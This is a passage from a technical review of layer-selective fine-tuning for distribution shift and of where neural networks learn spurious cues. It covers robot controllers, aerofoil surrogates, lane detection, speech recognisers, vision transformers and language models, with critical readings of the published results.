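Syed and colleagues then use the scores to set the sizes of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Pang and colleagues also used. LoRA adds a product $BA$ to a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. $B$ is $m \times k$ and $A$ is $k \times n$, where $k$ is the adapter's rank, so the adapter has $k(m + n)$ parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000. A higher rank allows more varied changes. Syed and colleagues give each region adapter parameters in proportion to $D(r)$ and freeze regions that score below 0.1.

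The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks completed under the combined shift, for the largest and smallest models. The adapters in each of the last five rows had about half as many parameters as rank-32 adapters throughout the network would have.

| What they tuned | 7 billion parameters | 93 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.4 | 18.6 |
| All weights | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Adapters spread evenly | 62.4 | 47.2 |
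| Adapters in the dominant region only | 56.1 | 41.5 |
| Adapters placed at random | 42.8 | 31.6 |
| Adapters placed by measured cost | 73.8 | 57.8 |
| Adapters placed by the diagnostic | 73.4 | 57.9 |

Placement mattered a great deal on this limited budget. With larger budgets, the advantage over evenly spread adapters narrowed.

Under the combined shift, putting the whole budget into the dominant region, an adapter version of surgical fine-tuning, did worse than spreading it evenly. But that shift changes the images, objects, layout and wording all at once, so repairing one region should work worst there. Syed and colleagues leave this method out of their comparison under the single shifts, where it should work better.

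### Tests on a real robot arm

The physical tests used the largest model, with 20 demonstrations for each of six shifts and 30 trials per method. Syed and colleagues also tested the tuned models on five of the shifts in a new scene, without further training. The table gives successes out of 30.

| Shift | Adapter parameters | All weights | Adapters spread evenly | Adapters placed by the diagnostic | New scene, all weights | New scene, diagnostic |
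|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 37 million | 25 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 23 |
| Target partly hidden | 32 million | 19 | 15 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| New object | 60 million | 24 | 21 | 26 | 8 | 21 |
| Reworded instruction | 3.1 million | 22 | 7 | 21 | 11 | 16 |
| New way to grasp | 60 million | 11 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| Mixed | 100 million | 24 | 21 | 25 | 9 | 20 |

Reworded instructions gave the clearest result. The diagnostic placed small, rank-3 adapters on the later layers of the language backbone. This came within one success of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Spreading a similar number of parameters over the whole network gave 7 successes, barely more than the 5 without any tuning. The repair was close to surgical fine-tuning, but a slightly lower diagnostic score would have frozen these layers too. On the robot, the rank is 32 times the score,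 rounded down, so a rank of 3 means the score was between 0.1 and 0.125.

The large advantage over full fine-tuning in new scenes may partly reflect when training stopped. Every method trained for ten passes through the data, but in simulation full fine-tuning began to overfit after about three. When Syed and colleagues used each method's best checkpoint in simulation, full fine-tuning stayed 0.5 to 2.6 points ahead of the diagnostic's adapters. On the robot, where the diagnostic beat the strongest rival adapter method, it did so by two to six successes, too few to be significant in any single test.

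The negative result came when an obstacle partly hid the target. The diagnostic's adapters succeeded 16 times, compared with 19 for AdaLoRA, which adjusts ranks during training, although this difference could also be chance. The scores were spread over the middle and late layers of the vision encoders, so there was no obvious place to concentrate the repair. Hiding part of the target also removes information from the image that no choice of layers can restore.

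### When a small change is not enough

A repair can fail because it changes the wrong layers or because it allows too little change in the right ones. Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, provide an example that helps separate these causes. They trained a U-Net to predict the airflow around aerofoils (wing cross-sections), which is much faster than solving the equations of fluid flow each time. The source data were about 255,000 simulations of one family of aerofoils, and the target data came from a different family. In a second version of the target, the simulations also modelled where smooth flow becomes turbulent, so both the shapes and the physics changed.

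They tuned on 1,000 target simulations, which covered either many aerofoils in about one flight condition each or fewer aerofoils in many conditions. The table gives the error in predicted lift.

| Part tuned | New shapes, many aerofoils | New shapes, fewer aerofoils | New shapes and physics, many aerofoils | New shapes and physics, fewer aerofoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4951 | 0.4951 | 0.3300 | 0.3300 |
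| Normalisation layers and head | 0.0478 | 0.0566 | 0.0602 | 0.0602 |
| Decoder (later part of the network) | 0.0358 | 0.0399 | 0.0479 | 0.0493 |
| Added convolutional adapter | 0.0353 | 0.0412 | 0.0464 | 0.0487 |
| All layers | 0.0329 | 0.0387 | 0.0421 | 0.0478 |
| New network trained from scratch | 0.0453 | 0.0537 | 0.0528 | 0.0605 |

Tuning the normalisation layers and head, which hold 0.05% of the weights, removed most of the original error. But a new network trained from scratch on the same 1,000 simulations did better in three of the four columns and equally well in the other, so keeping the old network gave no advantage. Although tuning normalisation layers is powerful in theory, rescaling this network's features was evidently not enough.

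This shift did not need new features throughout the network, however. The adapter left every original weight frozen and added 5% more parameters, and it achieved 60% to 93% of full fine-tuning's advantage over training from scratch. Tuning only the decoder achieved 46% to 92%. When Pochinapeddi and colleagues put the same adapter on a frozen network with random weights, the error on new shapes with fewer aerofoils rose from 0.0412 to 0.1117, so the adapter used what the original network had learned. They did not tune the earlier part of the network alone, and each figure comes from one sample of target data. The experiment therefore shows that this shift needed a larger change than normalisation layers allow, but not which layers had to change.

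In lane-marking detection, which layers need to change also depends on the size of the shift and, surprisingly, on its direction. In *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025) used a detector with a backbone that extracts features, a "neck" that combines features at different scales, and a head that predicts the position of each line. They moved it between city roads, more strongly curved roads and airport taxiways, where a single line runs down the centre. The results below are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of lines found with the share of detections that are correct.

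| Part tuned | City to curved roads | City roads to taxiways | Taxiways to city roads | Taxiways to curved roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Constants in the head | 71.6 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Head | 77.1 | 77.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Neck and head | 78.6 | 82.1 | 33.7 | 8.6 |
| Last two backbone layers, neck and head | 81.0 | 93.7 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| All layers | 81.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 76.5 |

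For the milder shift to curved roads, tuning the head and neck, about 4% of the parameters, came within three points of full fine-tuning. For taxiways, reaching a score above 90 also required changing the backbone.

Tuning the head alone scored 77.8 when a network trained on city roads was adapted to taxiways, but only 3.8 in the opposite direction. This is probably because a backbone trained on varied roads had features that could also describe a central line, while training only on taxiways did not require features for lines at the sides. The amount of target data cannot explain the failure, since there were 88,000 city images for tuning and only 3,500 taxiway images. Which layers must change thus depends on what the source network already represents, which cannot be determined from the difference between the two datasets alone.

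Khan and colleagues always tuned the head and then added earlier parts, so each step changed more weights as well as earlier ones. Their results don't rule out that tuning the backbone alone would have worked, as it might if the head only needed familiar features as input. They also trained for only three passes over the data, which may have limited the repairs that tuned fewer weights.

### Normalisation layers in vision transformers

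Normalisation layers may still be a good choice in other cases, despite the aerofoil result. Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* that in vision transformers these layers capture a shift in the data while leaving the network's knowledge of content intact. Their mathematical argument assumes that the change in the normalisation layers is proportional to the change in the data, so support for their claim has to come from experiments.

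The researchers pretrained a transformer without labels on either graphics (clip art, infographics and quick drawings) or pictures (photographs, paintings and sketches). They then added a head and tuned on the same group or the other one. The table shows the percentage accuracy when they used 1% or 50% of the labelled images.

| Pretrained on | Tuned and tested on | Head only, 1% | Head and normalisation, 1% | All layers, 1% | Head only, 50% | Head and normalisation, 50% | All layers, 50% |
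|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics | Graphics | 43.3 | 45.3 | 25.0 | 71.6 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| Pictures | Graphics | 43.8 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Pictures | Pictures | 45.5 | 45.0 | 23.3 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Graphics | Pictures | 39.8 | 40.2 | 24.0 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.6 |

Full fine-tuning did far worse than tuning the head alone when there were few labels, but matched or outperformed it when there were many. This agrees with the earlier evidence that freezing layers helps most when target data are scarce.

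With 50% of the labels, tuning the normalisation layers helped less when the two groups differed, which suggests that these layers are not especially good at repairing shifts. Tuning them added 4.7 points for graphics without a shift and 4.0 with one. For pictures, it added 2.3 points without a shift and took away 0.7 with one. The gain seems to have depended more on what the network had to classify than on whether the images were unfamiliar. Tan and colleagues obtained better results by training the head first and then the normalisation layers in alternating rounds, but their largest gain over simpler tuning, almost seven points on average, also came where there was no shift.

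The study also recorded which normalisation layers changed most in models for tissue images. Those before each attention layer generally changed more than those after it, but the depth of the largest changes varied from model to model. The study recommends tuning all the normalisation layers.

### Accents and speech recognition

For accented speech, most of the evidence favours repairing layers above the first few. This differs from noisy photographs, where the repair belongs in the first layers, even though an accent changes the sound of speech but not the words. *Accented Speech Recognition Inspired by Human Perception* (2021) tuned one layer of a speech recogniser at a time. Tuning the lower layers helped least, and tuning layer 12, near the middle, helped most. Among groups of layers, 9 to 15 did best.

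*Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models* (2026) offers a likely reason. In its 16-layer network, the middle layers carried the most information about phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. An accent changes how people pronounce phonemes, so it may be more like a feature-level shift than like background noise. Adapters on layers 6 to 16 worked as well as adapters on all 16, but restricting them to the middle layers (4 to 12) or to the upper layers raised the error rate.

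Two other results favour early layers. *Multi-Accent Adaptation based on Gate Mechanism* (2020) reports that a recogniser of accented Mandarin had an average error rate of 23.3% after tuning only the first layer, close to the 22.6% after tuning all layers. The tuning always started from the first layer, so the paper did not test whether a middle layer would have done better, and 80 hours of target speech left little reason to freeze any layers. *Replay to Remember* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which tuning the first encoder layer and the layer that joins the network's two branches gave 91% of the improvement from tuning the whole network.

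Measuring where features change can suggest yet another answer. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) tuned a speech recogniser for Garhwali, a language with little recorded training data, then measured how well a simple classifier could read speech from each layer's features. Tuning cut the classifier's error by 9 points at layer 4 and by 53 at layer 24. But the features at layer 24 include the effects of every change below it, so the larger improvement there does not mean that changes to the top layers caused most of it.

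### Language models

Shifts in text are harder to classify because text has no obvious counterpart to blur or sensor noise. In *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023) ranked the layers of BERT, an early language model, by Fisher score on 100 examples and tuned only the top one to five. This came within five percentage points of full fine-tuning on almost all the standard language tasks they tried. They concluded that the method works for changes of subject area or context but fails when language changes over time.

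That conclusion is weak, because they used their own judgement to assign each task a type of shift and did not compare old and new versions of the same task. One of their two examples of change over time, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, is also their example of a task that needs complex reasoning. Either the change over time or the need for complex reasoning could explain why tuning a few layers fell short.

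In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) studied a more clearly defined fault, in which a model answers correctly but in the wrong language. Given English instructions and a general-knowledge question in another language, Qwen-3-32B answered in the question's language only 8% of the time. The researchers then tuned the model on 2,000 examples.

| Layers tuned in Qwen-3-32B | Answers in the right language (%) | Correct answers (%) |
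|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 60.5 |
| Randomly chosen | 98.3 | 1.7 |
| Last two | 99.6 | 74.4 |
| All | 99.9 | 78.8 |

This resembles an output-level shift, since the model can already find the answer and has to express it differently. Tuning the last two layers corrected the language almost completely, as the original pattern predicts, although full fine-tuning scored four points higher on correct answers. The random choice is a poor control, because a model that drops to 2% correct has broken down more generally. Tuning two early or two middle layers would have better tested whether the last ones are special. Tamo and colleagues also point out that the middle layers kept their shared representation of different languages after the repair, but those layers were frozen and came before the tuned ones, so their representations of the same prompt could not have changed.

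The ranking of layers is different when a model learns mathematics. *DiaBlo* (2025) tuned a quarter of the layers of Llama3-8B at a time on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 60.7% for the first quarter, 58.9% for the second, 40.5% for the third and 31.6% for the last. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that adapters in a middle block reached 37.5% on the same kind of problem, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer, and that tuning only the bottom or top fifth of the layers reduced performance. Tuning the last layers worked poorly in both studies, but the results for the first layers differed. Both studies trained models to learn a skill, so they offer only indirect evidence about repairing a shift in a task that the model already performs.

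Language models also provide the best evidence that the distance a layer moves during fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much it needs to change. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different data. The upper layers moved furthest, but improved performance correlated most strongly with the distance moved by layers about 60% of the way up. This does not directly contradict the finding of Syed and colleagues, who tuned each region separately, because all the layers could change together in most of these runs. But it means that ranking layers by how far they move during ordinary fine-tuning would pick the wrong ones.

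Undoing fine-tuning in a few layers at a time gives yet another ranking of the layers. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restored four layers at a time to their values before tuning. Restoring the first four reduced the score to below 22% on four of five training sets, including about 3% and 4% on two of them. Restoring middle layers left it between 53% and 60% on all five. Part of the drop from restoring the first layers may come from breaking the fit between neighbouring layers, as in the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, so the result does not prove that those layers had to change.

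### Are separate modules easier to repair than layers in a stack?

Separate inputs should make it easier to locate a repair. A vision encoder that never receives the instruction produces the same features however someone words the instruction, so retraining the encoder cannot restore a distinction that the language part has lost. This follows from the network's architecture, so no experiment is needed to show it. In a single stack, however, a change at the input reaches every layer, and any of them might be able to compensate.

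When the image changes, the architecture leaves more regions that could make the repair. Image features pass from the vision encoder into later regions, including the action head, and each of these could learn to work with the altered features. The architecture alone therefore did not guarantee the large performance loss that experiments tied to the vision encoder after a change of appearance.

The robot results are more consistent than those from single stacks. The same kind of region dominated in five different controllers. In contrast, the best layers for an accent varied between speech recognisers, and the normalisation layers that changed most varied between vision transformers. However, choosing among three to six large regions is easier than choosing among dozens of layers, and Syed and colleagues designed most of their shifts to change one thing at a time. No experiment here applied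 the same shift to a modular network and a single stack of similar size, so the advantage of modules is plausible but unproven.

Finding the right module does not settle which of its layers to tune. When instructions were reworded on the real robot, the diagnostic selected the later layers of the language backbone, and tuning them worked. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that early layers were best for changes to raw images, which, like reworded instructions, enter a network at its first layer. Perhaps the backbone's early layers already processed the new wording correctly and the later ones failed to connect it with the right action. Testing this would require a robot trial with adapters on the early layers alone, which Syed and colleagues did not report.

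## In which layers does a network learn a spurious cue?

Repairing one block can compensate for a fault in another, so a successful repair doesn't show where a network learned a misleading cue. Finding that out requires training some layers on data with the cue and the others on data where the cue is useless. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) ran such experiments on image classifiers in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They found that no single block accounted for a cue's effect. Different cues entered at different depths, but a last layer trained on clean data removed most of the extra errors in every case.

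### Dividing the extra errors between backbone and last layer

Tsoy and Konstantinov compare two copies of a network. One trains on skewed data, in which the cue nearly always agrees with the label, and the other trains on clean data, in which the cue still appears but carries no information about the label. The skewed network makes more errors on clean test images, and the difference in errors is their measure of the harm done by the cue.

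To divide this harm between the backbone and the last layer, they train two hybrids. One combines the clean network's backbone with a last layer trained on skewed data, and the other combines the skewed network's backbone with a last layer trained on clean data. Let $E(b, h)$ be the error rate on clean test images when the backbone learned from data $b$ and the last layer from data $h$, each of which is either clean ($c$) or skewed ($s$). The extra error then splits in two ways:

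$$E(s,s) - E(c,c) = \underbrace{E(s,s) - E(c,s)}_{\text{encoding}} + \underbrace{E(c,s) - E(c,c)}_{\text{underuse}}$$

$$E(s,s) - E(c,c) = \underbrace{E(s,s) - E(s,c)}_{\text{amplification}} + \underbrace{E(s,c) - E(c,c)}_{\text{forgetting}}$$

*Spurious feature encoding* measures how much more a last layer trained on skewed data relies on the cue when the backbone was also trained on skewed data, rather than on clean data. *Core feature forgetting* compares the same two backbones, each with a last layer trained on clean data, to measure how much useful information the skewed backbone has lost or made hard to use. The other two terms describe the last layer, which may underuse the core features of a clean backbone or amplify the cue in a skewed one.

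The experiments used three cues. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a small handwritten digit blended into the top-left corner, which matched the image's class in the skewed data and was random in the clean data. In Waterbirds, it was the background. In CelebA, the researchers replaced blond men with blond women and darker-haired women with darker-haired men, so that gender predicted hair colour. The results below come from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with the skew applied to 127 of every 128 images. The two middle columns are approximate because they are calculated from the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

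| Error on clean test images (%) | Both parts clean | Clean backbone, skewed last layer | Skewed backbone, clean last layer | Both parts skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digits | 4.3 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 25.3 |
| Waterbirds | 2.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 18.2 |
| CelebA | 5.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 19.4 |

On Waterbirds, skewed training data adds 16.1 points of error. Training the backbone on data without the skew prevents 16.0 of those points, even when the last layer is still trained on skewed data. Training only the last layer on data without the skew removes 10.8. These figures add up to more than the total because most of the harm requires both a backbone that makes the cue easy to use and a last layer that uses it, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. The network learns to represent the cue in the backbone, but retraining the last layer can undo most of the damage.

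In a further test on CIFAR-10, a skewed last layer on a clean backbone made little use of the digits. On images whose digits always matched their class, the fully skewed ResNet-18 had an error of only 0.3%, because it used the digits. With a clean backbone and a skewed last layer, the error was 4.2%, the same as for the clean network. Perhaps the clean backbone had discarded the digits, or its other features already fitted the training images so well that the last layer would have gained little from using the digits.

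### Training the networks side by side

A hybrid is a fair comparison only if its blocks learn in the same way as those of the original networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train each hybrid in parallel with the network it borrows from, starting both from the same weights. At every step, they draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of each. To build a hybrid with a clean backbone, they update the clean network on the clean batch and the hybrid on the skewed batch, then copy the clean network's updated backbone into the hybrid. For a hybrid with a skewed backbone, they swap the roles of the two batches.

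All the blocks therefore train on the same number of images with the same optimiser, and the hybrid's own blocks adapt gradually to the borrowed ones. A repair, by contrast, begins after training has finished and may have only a few hundred clean images. The clean last layer in these experiments was trained on a clean version of the whole training set, so the errors it removed show what changing that layer can achieve when clean data are plentiful.

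### How deep the cue enters

The same method works for more than two parts. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into a first layer, four blocks and a last layer. Let $e_i$ be the error when the first $i$ of these six parts come from the clean network and the rest learn from skewed data. The encoding share of part $i$ is

$$\frac{e_{i-1} - e_i}{e_0 - e_6},$$

the fraction of the extra error that disappears when that part becomes clean too, given that everything before it already is. They tested ResNet-18, VGG-11 (an older convolutional network), ConvNeXt-T (a modernised one) and DeiT-Ti (a small vision transformer). The table gives encoding shares in per cent, averaged over five runs with AdamW. The final column gives the share of the extra error that a clean last layer removes when the rest of the network is skewed.

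| Data | Network | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Last layer | Removed by a clean last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digits | DeiT-Ti | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with digits | ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with digits | VGG-11 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 17.8 | 72.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 75.7 |
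| CIFAR-10 with digits | ConvNeXt-T | −1.8 | 6.7 | 24.6 | 67.6 | 3.3 | −0.1 | 80.7 |
| Waterbirds | DeiT-Ti | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 68.6 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 | 67.0 |
| Waterbirds | VGG-11 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 18.9 | 51.6 | 14.9 | 0.6 | 67.3 |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-T | 7.2 | 2.6 | 15.0 | 62.4 | 13.0 | 0.2 | 79.8 |
| CelebA | DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 | 84.7 |
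| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 | 80.2 |
| CelebA | VGG-11 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 27.7 | 60.0 | 0.1 | 66.9 |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt-T | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 59.4 | 17.5 | 87.9 |

The transformer encodes the digit in the corner early, with blocks 1 and 2 accounting for 80% of the encoding, while the convolutional networks encode it around block 3. All four networks encode gender mainly in block 4. This order makes sense because a digit is a simple local shape, whereas recognising gender requires features of the whole face.

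It also limits an earlier idea about which cues do harm. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) concluded that a spurious cue hurts only when it is easier to learn than the core features, and proposed looking for such cues in what the first layers learn early in training. That may work for the digits in the transformer. But gender more than tripled the error on CelebA, even though it is hardly a simpler feature than hair colour and the network learned it in late layers.

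The starting weights also affect which layers encode the cue. When DeiT-Ti trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights instead of pretrained ones, the first layer's encoding share rose from about 1% to 24%. In VGG-11, the encoding shifted toward later layers instead, and block 4's share rose from 9% to 52%. The skew also did more damage without pretraining. On Waterbirds, for example, the skewed ResNet-18's error rose from 18.2% to 36.7%.

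Across the pretrained networks, the dataset explained 45.7% of the variance in encoding shares, the architecture explained 26.3%, and the frequency of the skew explained only 0.4%. Knowing the cue and the network therefore allows a rough guess at which layers learn the cue, but the guess will not carry over to another cue or network.

### Where the harm can be undone

To measure forgetting shares, the experimenters instead start with a clean network and replace its parts with skewed ones, from the input upwards, while the remaining parts learn from clean data. Each part's share is the rise in error when it too is replaced. The last layer accounts for between 66.9% and 87.9% of the total rise, and block 4 for most of the remainder.

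Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that deep layers mostly forget core features. That wording is misleading for the last layer, which produces scores and has no features to lose. Its forgetting share is the difference between a skewed and a clean last layer on the same skewed backbone, which is exactly the amplification term in the two-part case. In practice, training only the last layer on clean data removes about two thirds to nine tenths of the extra error.

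The error that remains with a clean last layer can be substantial. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the skew raised the error from 7.2% to 52.4%, and a clean last layer would lower it to about 18%. Letting block 4 learn from clean data as well would remove 97% of the error the skew added. Across the 12 combinations in the table, block 4 and the last layer together account for 92% to 99% of the added error, even for the digits that enter mostly in earlier blocks. Nearly all the information needed to recognise the object therefore survives up to block 4, although the last layer alone cannot recover all of it.

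The last layer's share of the harm also depends on how strongly the cue predicts the label. For DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, that share fell from 80.6% to 63.7% when the skew applied to 15 of every 16 images instead of 127 of every 128. The 95% correlation in the standard Waterbirds training set is closer to the weaker skew. Because the weaker skew does less harm overall, a clean last layer would still leave less extra error, about 1.9 points compared with 2.7 for the stronger skew.

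The choice of optimiser explained 33.5% of the variance in forgetting shares, and the frequency of the skew explained 21.0%. The dataset (14.7%) and the architecture (9.1%) explained less. The nature of the cue therefore affects which layers learn it more than where the network can recover from it.

### One block at a time

Taking only one block from the clean network never removed all the extra error, which suggests that no single block held the shortcut. Block 3 of ConvNeXt-T came closest, preventing 77.7% of the extra error on Waterbirds and 76.4% on CIFAR-10. Single-block effects also do not sum to 100%. In the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they total 144%, because several blocks can each prevent part of the same harm. On CelebA, no block prevented more than about 12% of the extra error, and taking only block 4 of VGG-11 from the clean network raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov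 suggest that this block was poorly suited to carrying the gender cue, so the surrounding blocks mixed the cue with core features to pass it through.

The last-layer results are the most useful for understanding repairs. When Tsoy and Konstantinov kept the last layer from the skewed network and trained the rest of the network, the backbone, on clean data, at most 0.6% of the extra error remained. The skewed last layer did little lasting harm because the backbone learned features that suited it. In the opposite test, they kept the last layer from the clean network and trained the backbone on skewed data, which prevented at most 4.1% of the extra error.

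So the last layer's weights neither contain the shortcut nor protect against it. Training the last layer on clean data helps when its inputs are features from a backbone trained on skewed data, as in last-layer retraining, because the layer can then give less weight to features that carry the cue.

### Do the measures predict which layers to protect?

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested whether the two shares predict the effect of treating layers differently during training. They retrained three of the networks on skewed data, changing the learning rate or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in one block or two neighbouring blocks. In another experiment, they froze all but one block for most of training. They then used a regression to predict how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered.

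| Change | Variance explained ($R^2$) | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate threefold | 0.54 | 99 |
| Raise the learning rate threefold | 0.36 | 99 |
| Freeze all blocks but one | 0.32 | 54 |
| Raise weight decay tenfold | 0.07 | 99 |
| Lower weight decay tenfold | 0.05 | 99 |

A block's encoding and forgetting shares significantly predicted the effect of changing its learning rate or freezing it, but not of changing its weight decay. Slowing a block's training tended to help more if its encoding share was high and less if its forgetting share was high, and the reverse held for speeding it up. This agrees with the idea that training should limit learning in the blocks that encode the cue.

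But the fit is moderate, and part of it comes from separate terms for the first and last layers, which require no measurement of encoding or forgetting. The networks also continued to learn from skewed data, so the experiment is about preventing a shortcut rather than repairing one with clean examples. The method is also impractical for choosing layers, because measuring the shares means training many hybrids on a clean version of the dataset, and anyone who has that dataset could train the whole network on it.

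### Noise and marks in medical images

In medical images, too, the depth at which a network learns a cue depends on the cue's form. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh added artificial cues to chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. One cue was faint noise over the whole image, like the trace of a particular scanner. The others were small squares in a fixed or random position, standing in for hospital tags and treatment devices. After training a ResNet-18, they attached a small classifier, called a probe, to each intermediate layer and measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

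When the cue was noise, the probes became far more confident than probes on a clean-trained network, starting in the earliest layers. With squares, the large difference appeared only in later layers. Boland and colleagues reason that noise consists of low-level features that need little processing, whereas the network has to distinguish a square from other shapes.

These results show the depth at which a simple classifier can use a cue, which may not be the depth at which the network learned it. A probe that averages over the whole image might detect noise in the first layers of almost any network. The extra confidence also depended on the validation images used to decide when to stop training. In DenseNet-121, a larger network, it was much stronger when those images had the same skew as the training data than when they contained the cue equally often in both classes.

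Boland and colleagues then used the probes to discourage shortcuts during training. They trained a teacher network on a clean fifth of the data and a student on the remaining images, where the cue matched the diagnosis perfectly. The student learned from both the labels and the teacher, a technique called knowledge distillation. It had to match the teacher's predicted probabilities at the final output and at a chosen number of intermediate layers. The table shows the gap in detection rates between diseased patients whose images agreed with the learned cue and those whose images did not. A gap of 1 means detection depended entirely on the cue. The skin images came from a second task, detecting malignant lesions.

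| Intermediate layers matched | X-ray, noise | X-ray, fixed square | X-ray, random square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| 0 (final output only) | 0.831 | 0.662 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.617 |
| 5 | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| 9 | 0.301 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| 13 | 0.378 | 0.107 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
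| 17 | 0.272 | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.091 | 0.041 |

(The published gaps for a random square on skin images repeat the X-ray figures exactly, probably by mistake, so the table omits them.)

Matching five intermediate layers worked far better than matching the final output alone, and matching more than five brought no consistent benefit. Boland and colleagues drew a new random set of layers in every pass through the data, so guidance reached all depths during training. The result therefore does not show that any particular five layers are enough. The probe results suggest that early layers matter most for noise and later ones for squares, but Boland and colleagues did not test this.

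Part of the improvement may also come from the number of matching terms. Each term had the same weight in the loss, so matching five intermediate layers and the output gave matching the teacher about six times as much total weight as matching the output alone. In another comparison, without a teacher, penalising confident predictions in the intermediate layers also reduced the gap for a fixed square on X-rays, to 0.109, although overall accuracy was lower than with the teacher.

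### Tracing cues through language models

In language models, researchers have traced cues to units smaller than a layer. A transformer layer contains several attention heads (unrelated to the classification head), which move information between words. These are followed by an MLP, which processes each word's features separately. Researchers can switch off one of these units, or replace its output with the one it produces on another input, and see how the prediction changes.

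Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used this method on GPT-2, a small language model they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. About 72 such reviews among nearly 25,000 were enough for the model to learn the shortcut. Inserting the name associated with the opposite sentiment into a test review lowered accuracy by about 33 points on average.

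The first MLP added information about the actor to the name's features, and a few attention heads in late layers, mainly one, passed it to the position where the model made its prediction. To test this, Eshuijs and colleagues took reviews with a neutral name and copied in only the signals that these units had produced for the actor associated with negative reviews. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Switching off the late heads cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point.

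The easiest place to intervene was therefore the end of the path, although the path began in the first layer. It is less clear where training created the shortcut. The first MLP may have represented actors' names before any training on reviews, in which case only the later heads had to learn to use them. Eshuijs and colleagues did not compare the weights before and after training. They tested only one kind of cue, and they caution that other heads can sometimes compensate for those that are switched off.

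Results from larger models are narrower. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave models physics problems containing a detail that could not affect the answer. One problem was to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and its text included the floor area of the laboratory. When the area changed from 10 to 80 square metres, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still answered correctly, but the probability it gave to the right answer fell by almost two thirds. In half of the 140 sets of problems, an irrelevant change lowered that probability by a factor of at least 1.65.

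Switching off four attention heads in layer 16 of 28 eliminated this drop in 20 sets where it had been large, and one head produced nearly all the effect. But on average the intervention overcorrected, making the model more confident with the distracting detail than without it. It worked on some other kinds of irrelevant detail but failed for most problems that only restated a quantity in different units. The same procedure had no reliable effect in a Llama or a DeepSeek model. Mishra and colleagues also found that features in layer 18 best predicted which problems would cause a drop. So the layer where a cue's influence is easiest to detect can differ from the layer where an intervention stops it.

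*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), by Yan, Li and colleagues, examines Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with random or incorrect rewards, which can improve the model's scores on a benchmark whose answers it had already memorised. The paper places the trigger for recalling an answer in layers 18 to 20 and the main structural changes from layer 21 onwards. Neither location is exact. Copying activity from the trained model into the original one also restored correct answers at many earlier layers, and layers 18 to 20 were the last before this effect fell sharply. The evidence for structural change comes from replacing weight matrices and measuring the effect on the output, which shows how much a matrix matters but not how far training moved it. LLaMA showed no comparable pattern, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its not having memorised the benchmark.

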